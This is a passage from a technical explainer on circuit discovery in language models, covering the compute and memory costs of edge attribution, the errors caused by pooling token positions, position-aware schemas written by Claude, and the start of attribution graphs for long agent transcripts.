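Extending the softmax correction from nodes to edges costs much more. A component that changes the key at "Mary" can change how every later token attends to "Mary", and the correction has to recalculate those weights separately for each component that feeds the key. Kramár and colleagues calculate how much this multiplies the cost of the dot products for edges into queries and keys:

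multiplier = the smaller of (n + 1)/2 and dₖ·(1 + (n + 1)/(2d))

Here dₖ is the length of a key vector (128 in Llama-3-8B) and d is the width of the residual stream (4,096 in the same model). The two expressions come from doing the same multiplications in two different orders.

| Tokens in the prompt | Multiplier for edges into queries and keys |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 144 |
| 8,192 | 256 |
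| 100,000 | 1,691 |

At 8,192 tokens, the corrected scores for these edges would take roughly as much arithmetic as 130 forward passes. That is much more than plain edge attribution needs, but far less than 116 billion separate tests would take. Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving out GradDrop for edges, since a researcher can often see cancelling routes directly in the scores of the edges that lead out of a node.

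The next table compares the methods, with L as the number of layers. The last column excludes the passes, whose attention step already grows with the square of the prompt's length.

| Method | Passes through the model | Growth of the other arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, pooled | Up to E₀ forward | Negligible |
| ACDC, position-aware | Up to n·E₀ + 3A·n(n + 1)/2 forward | Negligible |
| Edge attribution, pooled or by position | 2 forward, 1 backward | Linear |
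| EAP-IG with m steps | About m + 2 forward, m backward | Linear |
| PEAP, cross-position edges computed literally | 2 forward, 1 backward | Cubic |
| PEAP, cross-position edges in closed form | 2 forward, 1 backward | Quadratic |
| AtP\*, nodes only | 2 forward, up to L + 1 backward | Quadratic |
| Edge attribution with the softmax correction | 2 forward, 1 backward | Quadratic |

The growth rates come from counting multiplications. Actual running times also depend on how well the calculation suits the hardware, and a method with few multiplications can still be slow if it spends most of its time moving data.

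### Memory

Storage becomes a problem before arithmetic does when gradient methods are run on long prompts. The sizes below are calculated for Llama-3-8B at 8,192 tokens, with 16-bit activations and gradients and 32-bit scores.

| What is stored | Size | Growth with prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled edge scores | 6.4 MB | None |
| Model weights | 16 GB | None |
| Activation differences, one full-width vector per component | 71 GB | Linear |
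| Gradients, one full-width vector per input | 208 GB | Linear |
| Attention weights for all heads | 137 GB | Quadratic |
| Within-position edge scores | 52 GB | Linear |
| Cross-position edge scores | 412 GB | Quadratic |

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. Some of the larger memory requirements are easy to reduce. Before multiplication by the output matrix, a head's output has only 128 entries, as do its query, key and value. Storing these short vectors and expanding them to 4,096 entries only when needed reduces the activation differences and gradients from 279 GB to about 13 GB. The attention weights take 4.3 GB per layer, and the researcher can compute, use and discard them one layer at a time.

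The edge scores are harder to reduce because they are the result of the search. They take 465 GB, compared with about 100 MB for a 16-token prompt, and would take 62 TB for the hypothetical 100,000-token prompt. When there are too many edges to store, Kramár and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest estimates, or those above a threshold.

That works for a single prompt but is harder when averaging over a dataset, because an edge with a modest score on the first prompt may have one of the highest averages after 500. Discarding it early could change the circuit. The researcher could instead score the edges into one layer at a time, average over all the prompts, and keep only the highest averages before moving to the next layer. At 8,192 tokens, the scores for any one layer of Llama-3-8B would then take up at most about 16 GB, but the researcher would have to run the model's passes on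 every prompt 32 times, once per layer.

Haklay and colleagues assemble a circuit by starting from the logits at the final token and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then remove any node with no path back to an embedding. This procedure creates a further difficulty, because a low-scoring edge can be the only link between two important parts of the circuit, and a list of the highest scores in the whole graph may leave it out.

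## What goes wrong when positions are pooled?

A pooled search sums each edge's scores across all tokens before ranking the edges. Haklay and colleagues describe two errors this can cause. Cancellation occurs when an edge's strong positive and negative effects at different tokens sum to nearly zero. Overestimation occurs when an edge with weak effects at many tokens outranks an edge with a strong effect at one.

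### Cancellation

Consider an edge that supplies the keys of a Name Mover Head in the IOI circuit. Suppose that patching this edge at any name makes the head attend less to that name. At "Mary", the patch lowers the logit difference, say by 2.4. At each of the two "John" tokens it raises the logit difference, say by 1.1. The pooled score is:

−2.4 + 1.1 + 1.1 = −0.2

The edge ranks near the bottom, although it has a sizeable effect at three different tokens. Haklay and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which scores of 100 and −100 add up to zero, so the most important edge at the first position ranks last overall.

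Patching the edge at every token together would change the logit difference by only about 0.2, so a search that must keep or drop the edge everywhere might drop it. A reader of the finished circuit would then wrongly conclude that the edge plays no part in the task. How much the effects cancel also depends on the rest of the model. If the researcher has already ablated other edges and the head no longer attends to "John", the two positive effects disappear, and dropping the edge lowers the logit difference by the full 2.4.

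Kramár and colleagues noted that an edge's effects can cancel between examples when a search averages over a dataset. Haklay and colleagues found that these effects also cancel within a single prompt, so running the search on one example at a time doesn't solve the problem.

### Overestimation

Suppose one edge scores 2.0 at the final "to" and zero everywhere else, while a second edge scores 0.2 at each of the fourteen tokens. The second edge ranks higher because its total is 2.8. A pooled circuit counts each as one edge. A position-aware circuit gets an effect of 2.0 from a single copy of the first edge, but must include fourteen copies of the second to get 2.8.

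Longer prompts make this worse. An edge needs an average score of more than 0.14 per token to outrank a single effect of 2.0 in a fourteen-token prompt, but only more than 0.002 in a 1,000-token prompt.

### How much the rankings change

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on IOI with GPT-2 small. They scored the edges with ordinary edge attribution patching and ranked them under three pooling rules. With s(x,t) for an edge's score at token t of example x, the rules are:

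- Absolute sum: Σ (over x) Σ (over t) |s(x,t)|
- Signed sum: Σ (over x) |Σ (over t) s(x,t)|
- Maximum: Σ (over x) max (over t) |s(x,t)|

Scores from different tokens can cancel only in the signed sum, so comparing it with the absolute sum measures cancellation. The maximum counts only the strongest token in each example, so comparing it with the absolute sum measures overestimation.

For each comparison, they took the top 1%, 5% and 10% of edges under each rule and calculated the share of one list that was missing from the other. Two lists can also differ by chance, because the scores depend on which examples the researcher uses. As a control, they applied the same rule to three subsets of the data and compared the resulting lists. The table gives the control values in brackets.

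| Edges compared | Cancellation: lists differ by | Cancellation: rank correlation | Overestimation: lists differ by | Overestimation: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% (3.9%) | 0.760 (0.985) | 17.5% (3.6%) | 0.772 (0.984) |
| Top 5% | 13.4% (2.4%) | 0.831 (0.991) | 14.6% (2.1%) | 0.811 (0.993) |
| Top 10% | 12.1% (2.3%) | 0.877 (0.992) | 12.4% (2.2%) | 0.864 (0.993) |

All the differences from the control are statistically significant (p < 0.01). Changing the pooling rule replaces about 56 of the top 325 or so edges (1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 pooled edges), compared with about 13 when only the data change. The lists differ most at the top, where a small circuit gets its edges.

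The experiment shows that the pooling rule affects which edges look important, but it doesn't show which list is better, since neither is a known correct answer. The overestimation figure should be read with care because the comparison leaves out the signed sum, which pooled searches normally use. The cancellation figure may be too low for many searches. Haklay and colleagues took the absolute value within each example, whereas a search that averages signed scores over the dataset can also lose effects that cancel between examples.

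The percentages are also weak evidence about faithfulness. Haklay and colleagues didn't build or ablate a circuit for this comparison, and the edges that changed places may have been close to the cutoff or replaceable by others. Circuits with quite different edges can work equally well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for the same task from different sets of input tokens, the circuits differed in structure, but the edges that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. The evidence on faithfulness comes from separate tests of finished circuits, in which position-aware circuits did better at small sizes.

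### Choosing a pooling rule

Any single total loses some information about an edge's scores at fourteen tokens. The next table applies the three rules to four invented edges, including those from the examples above.

| Scores at the fourteen tokens | Signed sum (size) | Absolute sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 at "Mary", +1.1 at each "John" | 0.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| +2.0 at the final "to" only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
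| +0.2 at every token | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| +0.2 at seven tokens, −0.2 at seven | 0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The signed sum misses the edge that acts on the names because that edge's positive and negative effects cancel. The absolute sum prevents this cancellation and ranks that edge first. But it also makes overestimation worse, ranking the edge with weak effects of both signs above the edge with a strong effect at "to".

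The maximum ranks the two edges with strong effects first. But it ranks the edge with +0.2 at every token tied for last, even though patching that edge everywhere would change the metric more than patching any of the others. The maximum underrates edges whose effects are small at each token but add up to a large total.

The choice matters more as prompts get longer. Suppose an irrelevant edge has a random score at each token, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A second edge has a real effect at one token and scores of zero elsewhere. The table shows roughly how large that effect must be for the second edge to rank higher.

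| Tokens in the prompt | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 798 | 3.4 |
| 8,192 | 91 | 6,536 | 3.9 |

Random scores partly cancel in the signed sum, so it grows with the square root of the prompt's length, while the absolute sum grows in proportion to the length because nothing cancels. Real scores are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these growth rates only indicate how differently the two sums behave on long prompts.

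Unlike the signed sum, the absolute sum is never smaller than the largest score at any token. A researcher who discards every edge with an absolute sum below some threshold can therefore be sure that no discarded edge scored above the threshold at any token.

### Aligned and unaligned examples

Researchers often pool positions because their examples don't line up. If the fifth token is a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, averaging the scores at position five across prompts is meaningless. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses a different rule for each kind of data. Its nodes are learned features, plus error terms for the part of each activation that the features don't reconstruct.

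Marks and colleagues kept the positions separate when the prompts came from a template. One of their tasks tests whether Pythia-70M, a small open model, predicts a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next word should be "does" rather than "do". The subject is always at the same position, so they treated the same feature at two positions as two nodes and averaged each node's effect over the examples. In the resulting circuit, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of the relative clause, and the model uses them to move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where it predicts the verb.

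For data without a template, Marks and colleagues summed each feature's effects over all tokens in an example and then averaged over examples, so each feature appears in the circuit once. Because the sum is signed, positive and negative effects can cancel, and they don't report how often this happens.

Features should show less cancellation than attention heads, because sparse features are inactive at most tokens, while a head produces some output at every token. These experiments had no counterfactual prompt, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. That has no effect at tokens where the feature is already zero, which leaves few nonzero terms in the sum.

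Pooled scores were good enough for at least one practical purpose. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict profession, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, and the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then found the features that affected its output and removed the ones that a human judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the rate at which its output matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The edit removes a feature wherever it occurs, so the researchers didn't need to know which tokens it mattered at.

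### A task on which pooling changes little

The main evidence that pooling can be harmless comes from an appendix to the June 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. In their copying task, the model is given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. To test whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare tokens, they drew the tokens from four frequency bands and, as a control, from the natural frequency distribution. They repeated each of these five conditions three times on each of the five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

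To check whether pooling had hidden a difference between the bands, Bayat Makou and colleagues used integrated gradients to recalculate the attribution score of each edge separately at each token. They compared runs from different bands by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two runs distribute attribution in the same proportions. Keeping the positions separate barely changed how similar the circuits looked: depending on the model, the similarities were 0.948 to 0.987 with pooled scores and 0.949 to 0.982 with scores by position.

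The cancellation between tokens was also modest, at 7–13% of the total absolute attribution, with the size of the signed sums making up the other 87–93%. This isn't directly comparable with the 17.1% on IOI, which is based on a count of edges that enter or leave a list. The Pythia figure is a share of the total attribution, so the strongest edges dominate it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did find that, among edges that two circuits shared, the distribution over tokens was slightly more similar within a band than between bands. The difference was one or two percentage points of attribution at different tokens. They point out that this isn't evidence of different mechanisms, because they didn't test whether a position-aware circuit from one band works on another.

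Copying is probably a mild case, because few tokens can have non-zero scores. The original and counterfactual prompts are identical for the first 17 tokens, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so every attribution score at those 17 tokens is exactly zero. Only five tokens remain, and the last, where the model makes its prediction, has 64–74% of the attribution. In the IOI example about Mary and John, the two prompts first differ at the second token, so 13 of the 14 tokens can have non-zero scores. The components of the hand-built IOI circuit also act at several of those tokens.

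The concentration on one token only partly explains the low cancellation. Even with 74% of the attribution at the last token, up to 52% could cancel if every edge had the opposite sign at the other four tokens. The actual figure is far lower, so the signs must mostly agree. IOI prompts contain two competing names, and an edge can favour different names at different tokens. A copying prompt has only one correct continuation, which may make opposing effects less likely.

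The comparison also doesn't show whether pooling finds the right edges, since two pooled circuits can both miss the same edge and still look alike. The scores cover edges within a position but not edges between positions, so the comparison would not detect a head that read the same information from a different token.

### Testing the same circuit with and without positions

Pooling can also affect the test of a finished circuit. A position-aware test keeps a head's normal output only at the tokens the circuit assigns to it, while a pooled test keeps that output at every token. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven earlier studies. Three ablated at all tokens, three ablated at specific tokens, and one found its circuit at specific tokens but tested it without distinguishing between tokens.

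That seventh study concerns a small model, with four attention layers and no MLPs, that completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument. In the original test, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%, according to *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. When Miller and colleagues restricted each part of the circuit to its assigned tokens, the circuit's score dropped sharply. They concluded that the components also contribute significantly at tokens the circuit leaves out, contributions that the pooled test had included.

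Miller and colleagues report that ignoring positions had the opposite effect on IOI, consistently lowering the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered. This is surprising if the pooled test leaves more of the model running, as it does for the Python circuit. The extra copies of the circuit's heads may, on balance, push the output towards the wrong name, which would fit the opposing effects that cause cancellation. Miller and colleagues don't test this explanation.

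A lower score isn't always worse. When individual edges were ablated at the specified tokens, the closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed, the IOI circuit recovered a median of well over 100% of the logit difference. The circuit exaggerated the model's preference for the right name, so a test that lowered the score could bring it closer to the full model's.

Scores from pooled and position-aware tests therefore aren't directly comparable. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at particular tokens if its description specifies them. A pooled circuit can pass a pooled test, but that result doesn't show where in the prompt the computation happens.

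### When pooling is safe

Pooling is reasonable when a researcher wants to know which components matter and the answer doesn't depend on token position, as when removing a feature from a classifier at every token. It is also fairly safe when most of an edge's effect occurs at one token, or when its effects at different tokens have the same sign and the researcher doesn't mind keeping the edge at tokens where it has little effect.

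A researcher can check these conditions with little overhead by keeping a running signed sum, absolute sum and maximum for each edge. For Llama-3-8B, these take about 19 MB, compared with 52 GB for all the within-position scores of an 8,192-token prompt. They are calculated within each prompt, so token positions don't have to line up across examples. If the absolute sum is much larger than the signed sum for many edges, effects are cancelling. If the maximum and the signed sum select different edges, and the difference is larger than between random subsets of the data, the pooled ranking depends on the pooling rule. Neither check has an established threshold, but the 7–13% cancellation in the copying task is a useful reference point for a mild case.

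The check also applies to partial pooling, such as averaging over the tokens in a conversation turn, because scores can cancel inside any group of tokens. It doesn't cover cross-position edges, so tracing how information moves between tokens requires a position-aware graph even if no scores cancel.

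## Can tokens with the same role be grouped across examples?

To average scores over many prompts without pooling positions, a researcher has to know which tokens correspond across the prompts.

The repeated name is the tenth token in the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" but the thirteenth in "Then, Matthew and Michael had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", where the tenth token is a comma.

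One solution is to generate every prompt from the same template, as in Greater-Than. Another is to align only the tokens that matter. Wang and colleagues identified five single-token roles that all the IOI templates share: the recipient's name, the two mentions of the giver, the token after the first mention, and the final token. Haklay and colleagues note that earlier automatic methods that could separate positions had been tried only in narrow or highly templated settings. They propose extending shared roles to the whole prompt.

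### Dividing prompts into spans

A schema is an ordered list of labels that applies to every prompt in a dataset. Each label stands for a span, a run of consecutive tokens, and together the spans cover the whole prompt. The schema that Haklay and colleagues wrote by hand for IOI has nine spans. It would divide the two prompts above like this:

| Span | First prompt (14 tokens) | Second prompt (15 tokens) |
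|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | Then , |
| IO (recipient) | Mary | Matthew |
| and | and | and |
| S1 (giver, first mention) | John | Michael |
| S1+1 (next token) | went | had |
| action1 | to the store , | a long argument , and afterwards |
| S2 (giver, second mention) | John | Michael |
| action2 | gave a drink | said |
| to | to | to |

Each of the five roles from the hand-built circuit has its own span, so a circuit defined over these spans can still distinguish "went" from the second "John". The schema groups only tokens that the hand-built explanation doesn't use.

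### From tokens to spans and back

The search then runs in four steps:

1. Score every edge in each prompt's own token-level graph with PEAP.
2. Add up the scores that fall within the same spans, and average the totals over the prompts.
3. Build a circuit from the averaged scores.
4. Convert the circuit back to tokens in each prompt and test it.

The second step uses an abstract graph with the same structure as the model's graph for a prompt of k tokens, where k is the number of spans. Each abstract edge stands for a set of token-level edges. A within-position edge at "action1" stands for four edges in the first prompt and six in the second. A cross-position edge from "action1" to "action2" stands for 4 × 3 = 12 edges in the first prompt and 6 × 1 = 6 in the second. Edges between tokens in the same span become an edge from the span to itself.

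If D is the set of prompts and f(x,e) is the set of token-level edges in prompt x that abstract edge e stands for, the score of e is:

score(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ (over x in D) Σ (over e′ in f(x,e)) score of e′ in x

For example, suppose an edge at "action1" scores 0.1 at each of the four tokens in the first prompt and at each of the six in the second. Its totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so its average is 0.5. If the same edge at "S2", the second mention of the giver, scores 1.8 in one prompt and 2.2 in the other, its average is 2.0. The search can therefore keep the edge at "S2" and drop it at "action1".

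Haklay and colleagues build the circuit with the same greedy algorithm they use for a token-level graph, an algorithm they adapted from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The algorithm works backwards from the logits, each time adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit.

Suppose the strongest edge into the logits comes from a head at "to" and has a score of 3.0, while the next strongest scores −2.0. The algorithm adds the head first, and the edges into that head then become candidates. If one of them is a value edge from "IO" with a score of 2.5, the algorithm adds it before the edge with −2.0. An edge with a score of 2.8 elsewhere in the graph can't be added until the node it leads into is in the circuit. The algorithm stops after a chosen number of steps.

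To test the circuit, the researcher replaces each abstract edge with all the token-level edges it stands for and ablates everything else. If the circuit contains the cross-position edge from "action1" to "action2", all twelve of its token-level edges in the first prompt remain, including any that do nothing.

### What grouping saves

The formula for edges in a position-aware graph also gives the size of the abstract graph, with k in place of n:

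E(k) = k·E₀ + 3A·k(k + 1)/2

The table applies it to the handwritten schemas and one example prompt from each task.

| Task and model | Tokens | Spans | Token-level edges | Abstract edges | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 14 | 9 | 500,234 | 311,859 | 38% |
| IOI, Llama-3-8B | 14 | 9 | 22.6 million | 14.5 million | 36% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 423,588 | 423,588 | 0% |
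| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | 21 | 13 | 34.2 million | 21.0 million | 39% |

On prompts this short, the main benefit of a schema is that it makes it possible to average scores across examples. The Greater-Than schema gives each token its own span, so it doesn't reduce the number of edges. With a single span for the whole prompt, GPT-2 small would have 32,923 abstract edges, which are the edges of the pooled graph plus three links for each head.

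The size of the abstract graph depends on the number of labels, not the length of the prompt. If a schema with 20 spans fitted an 8,192-token prompt, the abstract graph for Llama-3-8B would have about 32.5 million edges instead of 116 billion. But the model would still have to process all 8,192 tokens, and PEAP would still have to score every token-level edge before adding up the scores, so the passes and dot products would take as much compute as they do without a schema.

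Grouping does reduce storage, because the researcher can add each token-level score to its span's total and then discard it, keeping about 130 MB of scores instead of 465 GB. All the prompts share the same abstract edges, so the researcher can keep adding to the same totals across a dataset and doesn't have to decide early which edges to drop.

### Which tokens belong together

A span is a small pooled region, so pooling errors can also occur inside it. The invented edge from the discussion of cancellation scores −2.4 at "Mary" and +1.1 at each "John". The handwritten schema puts the three names in separate spans and preserves all three scores. In one of the machine-written schemas that Haklay and colleagues print, a span called "Primary Subjects" contains the first two names and the word between them. With that schema, the edge would get a single score of −2.4 + 1.1 = −1.3 for those two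 names, and the circuit could not keep it at one without the other.

Long spans also bias the selection towards edges with many weak effects. The greedy algorithm ranks edges by total score, so an abstract edge that stands for twelve token-level edges can outrank a single edge that is stronger than any of the twelve.

Splitting a prompt too finely can also be a problem if an effect is spread over it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares patching at the final token with patching at all 34 tokens of a prompt together. The attention output of layer 18 had no visible effect in the first test but a prominent one in the second. The paper attributes this to small contributions from the layer at several positions, each too weak to notice alone. A search over spans might rank each of them too low to include.

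### Having a language model write the schema

Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of the dataset and the model, and someone then has to apply the schema to hundreds of prompts. Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, for both tasks.

To create a schema, the pipeline samples three groups of five prompts and generates one candidate schema per group. Claude then receives all fifteen prompts and the three candidate schemas, which it combines into one. Claude tries to apply this schema to each of the fifteen prompts. If the result breaks a rule, the pipeline returns a description of the error and Claude tries again, up to three times per prompt. If Claude fails on 20% or more of the prompts, the whole process restarts.

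Once a schema passes, Claude applies it to every prompt in the dataset, one at a time. A valid application has all the labels in the right order and assigns every token to exactly one span. Empty spans are necessary because only some IOI prompts include a word like "afterwards" between the two actions, but the pipeline accepts them only after several attempts without them have failed.

Haklay and colleagues discard prompts with invalid applications and accept a run only if at least 90% are valid. They ran the pipeline three times for each setting. By their reported figures, 14 of the 42 runs fell below 90%, the worst at 48.1%, but every setting had at least one run that passed. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o failed to meet the thresholds. Both models date from 2024, so their failure is weak evidence of what current models could do.

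A valid application of a schema can still put tokens in the wrong span. As a check, a person applied the machine-written schemas to each template, and Haklay and colleagues measured how many spans matched. In the runs they selected, agreement ranged from 81.5% to 100%. They kept the incorrect applications in the data because no automatic test could find them in general, and they expected the errors to lower faithfulness.

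### Showing the model which tokens matter

Claude sees only the text, so it may group tokens that the analysed model treats very differently. To prevent this, Haklay and colleagues built a second version of the pipeline that includes a saliency mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks the important tokens in each prompt. The saliency of token t is:

s(t) = ‖e(t) · ∇M(t)‖

Here e(t) is the token's embedding and ∇M(t) is the gradient of the metric with respect to that embedding. They apply a softmax to these values and mark a token with 1 if its share is greater than 1/n, the share it would have if all n tokens were equally important. Computing the mask takes one forward and one backward pass.

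In one IOI prompt about Michael and Matthew, the mask for GPT-2 small marks the three names and the word "afterwards". The instructions tell Claude to give a token its own span if the masks mark its role in many of the examples. One resulting schema has ten spans, including separate spans for "First Person" and "Second Person".

Haklay and colleagues also tried two other measures of importance, one based on patching each token's embedding and the other on summing the attribution scores of all the nodes at a token. The resulting schemas were very similar. The researchers chose the gradient because the other two measures require a second dataset to supply replacement values.

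### How faithful the circuits are

Haklay and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, and Llama-3-8B on IOI and Winobias. For each task they sampled 500 prompts to find the circuit and another 500 to test it. For IOI and Greater-Than, they used only prompts that the model answers correctly.

Haklay and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size, on axes marked from 32 to about 131,000 edges for GPT-2 small and from about 2,000 to 8.4 million for Llama-3-8B. In both models and all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than pooled circuits. On Greater-Than, they describe the difference as orders of magnitude.

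The three kinds of schema were closer to one another:

| Task and model | Comparison of schemas |
|---|---|
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Human and saliency-guided about equal; unguided worse in small circuits, better in large ones |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Automatic schemas close to the human one |
| IOI, Llama-3-8B | Automatic schemas slightly better in the main results, but no significant difference over all trials |
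| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | Saliency guidance helped in the main results; the human schema was generally best over all trials |

The main results come from runs that Haklay and colleagues say they chose by validity, which should not favour schemas that happened to give faithful circuits. Their appendix shows all three trials, and the advantage over pooled circuits appears in each. The saliency mask helped less consistently. In some IOI trials with GPT-2 small, the unguided schema did nearly as well.

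The Greater-Than result shows how one poor grouping can enlarge a circuit. The human and saliency-guided schemas separate the first two digits of the start year from the last two, but the unguided schema puts all four in one span. For a war that began in 1732, the original and counterfactual prompts first differ at the last two digits ("32" and "01"), so the model's activations at "17" are identical in both. A circuit with the four-digit span has to include each within-position edge it keeps at the start year twice, once at "17" and once at "32", even though ablating the copy at "17" with counterfactual values changes nothing.

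This makes the circuit larger at the same faithfulness, which fits the unguided schema's poor results at small sizes. It doesn't explain why that schema overtakes the others in larger circuits.

On Winobias, soft faithfulness fell sharply as the circuits grew, then recovered. Near the drop, the circuits often gave the correct answer, even though Haklay and colleagues had selected prompts on which the full model gets it wrong. If the full model's logit difference is −2.0, in favour of the biased answer, and a small circuit's is +1.0, in favour of the correct one, the circuit's soft faithfulness is −0.5. Larger circuits reproduced the bias again.

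The drop was larger when the search separated positions. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the circuits include components that influence both answers, but did not analyse those components. On this task, a small position-aware circuit can be a good description of how the model could resolve the pronoun but not of what it actually does.

### The effect of counting edges by token

The comparison with pooled circuits depends on how one measures circuit size. Haklay and colleagues average circuit sizes over prompts because span lengths vary, which means they count token-level edges. They also say a pooled circuit must include the same edges at all positions. Together, these details imply that each pooled edge counts once for every token.

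Suppose a pooled search and a position-aware search find the same 100 connections between components in a fourteen-token prompt, and each connection matters at only one token. The position-aware circuit has 100 edges, while the pooled circuit has 1,400 because it counts each connection at all fourteen tokens. The position-aware curve would be ahead by a factor of 14 even though both searches found the same connections.

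This way of counting makes sense for measuring how much of the model stays active during the test, since the pooled circuit keeps all fourteen copies, but it is less suited to measuring how much a reader has to learn. Choosing one edge from GPT-2 small's 32,491 pooled edges takes about 15 bits of information, and choosing one from the 500,234 position-aware edges takes about 19. By that measure, the pooled circuit is smaller, at roughly 1,500 bits against 1,900 for the position-aware circuit.

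On Greater-Than, counting each edge once per token multiplies the size of a pooled circuit by 12. Only five of the 12 copies of each edge can affect the result, because the two prompts are identical for the first seven tokens. If "orders of magnitude" means a factor of about 100, the counting rule explains a factor of 12, and better selection of edges would have to explain the remaining factor of about 8.

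The rule would explain more if the pooled count also included the cross-position links inside each head. In a twelve-token prompt, each head has 3 × 78 = 234 such links. A pooled circuit with 100 edges and 20 heads would then count as 1,200 + 4,680 = 5,880 token-level edges. That is about 59 for each pooled edge, which would reduce a hundredfold gap to less than a factor of two.

For the other tasks, the basic multiplier is the prompt length, about 16 tokens for IOI and 21 for Winobias. The same plot for a 1,000-token prompt would therefore show a gap of up to a thousandfold between two searches that found the same connections. The faithfulness curves are good evidence that a researcher can switch off most copies of an edge without harming the circuit, but much weaker evidence that a position-aware search finds better connections. The differences in edge rankings on IOI support that second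 claim more directly.

### When prompts don't share an order

A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, because attention only carries information forward. An edge can run from the recipient (Mary) to the giver (John) in "Mary and John", but it would have to run backwards in "John and Mary".

Haklay and colleagues therefore split IOI into two datasets, one for each order of the names, with a separate schema and circuit for each. They point out that a single schema could cover both orders by putting both names in one span, but this would mix the signals the task depends on. They likewise made eight datasets from Winobias's 33 pairs of templates, because the correct profession can come first or second and each order has four combinations of pronoun and stereotype.

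Each split leaves fewer examples per circuit and creates another circuit to compare with the rest. If a dataset's prompts contain m parts that can come in any order, covering every order takes up to m! schemas, or 24 for four parts. Haklay and colleagues leave a more flexible ordering to future work.

There is also no agreed standard for a good schema. Validity shows only that Claude followed the rules, and agreement with a human shows only that Claude applied its own labels sensibly. The remaining test is the faithfulness of the circuit, which the researcher can measure only after the whole search. A schema also may not transfer between models. Haklay and colleagues suggest that their IOI schema, based on the circuit in GPT-2 small, may fit Llama-3-8B poorly.

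### Work since 2025

Some later work still pools positions, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied PEAP to models that grade text. They chose PEAP because a grader has to compare separate parts of a prompt, such as a premise and a hypothesis. They tested five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five grading tasks. In 21 of the 25 combinations, restoring at most 200 edges in a run on the counterfactual prompt recovered nearly all of the difference in the model's rating, while restoring random edges recovered almost none of it.

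These results extend PEAP to larger models and less artificial tasks. They don't show how much the separate positions contributed, because the faithfulness curves compare the circuits to random edges, not to pooled circuits.

Feldhus and colleagues also had to deal with cancellation between examples. A schema doesn't prevent this, because it averages signed scores and positive ones can offset negative ones. The original prompt deserves the higher rating in half of their pairs and the counterfactual does in the rest, so a plain average would cancel much of the signal. They therefore corrected for the direction of each pair.

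PEAP also requires the two prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, because it subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's token by token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) argues that the prompts should match in surface form and tokenization as well, since the difference otherwise includes accidental changes in wording. A schema can't align the prompts, because it groups the scores only after PEAP has computed them.

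Feldhus and colleagues compared circuits from different tasks by dropping the token positions and counting an edge as shared if it connected the same components. On Gemma-3-12B, the 200-edge circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. This shows that the tasks use many of the same parts of the model, but not whether those parts act on corresponding parts of the prompt.

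## Why are long contexts and agent transcripts harder still?

PEAP compares two prompts of the same length, and a schema needs many prompts whose parts come in the same order. An attribution graph needs only one prompt, so a researcher can use it on a text with no closely matching prompt.

An agent transcript records a model's messages, its calls to tools such as a search engine or a code runner, and the tools' outputs while the model carries out a task. It can run to many thousands of tokens. By contrast, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) developed attribution graphs on prompts as short as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

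### How an attribution graph is built

The nodes are mostly learned features. Ameisen and colleagues get them from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from a small number of active features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

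For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with these features and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, so the activations match the original model exactly. They also fix each head's attention weights and the residual stream's normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so a feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

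A node can be an active feature at one token, a token's embedding, an error term or a candidate output token. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight:

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s → t) is the rate at which the target's input changes as that activation changes. The rate covers every path through attention heads and the residual stream that doesn't pass through another feature. If the activation is 3 and the rate is 0.5, the source contributes 1.5 to the target's input. One backward pass from a target gives the weights of all the edges into it, so the full graph takes one backward pass per target.

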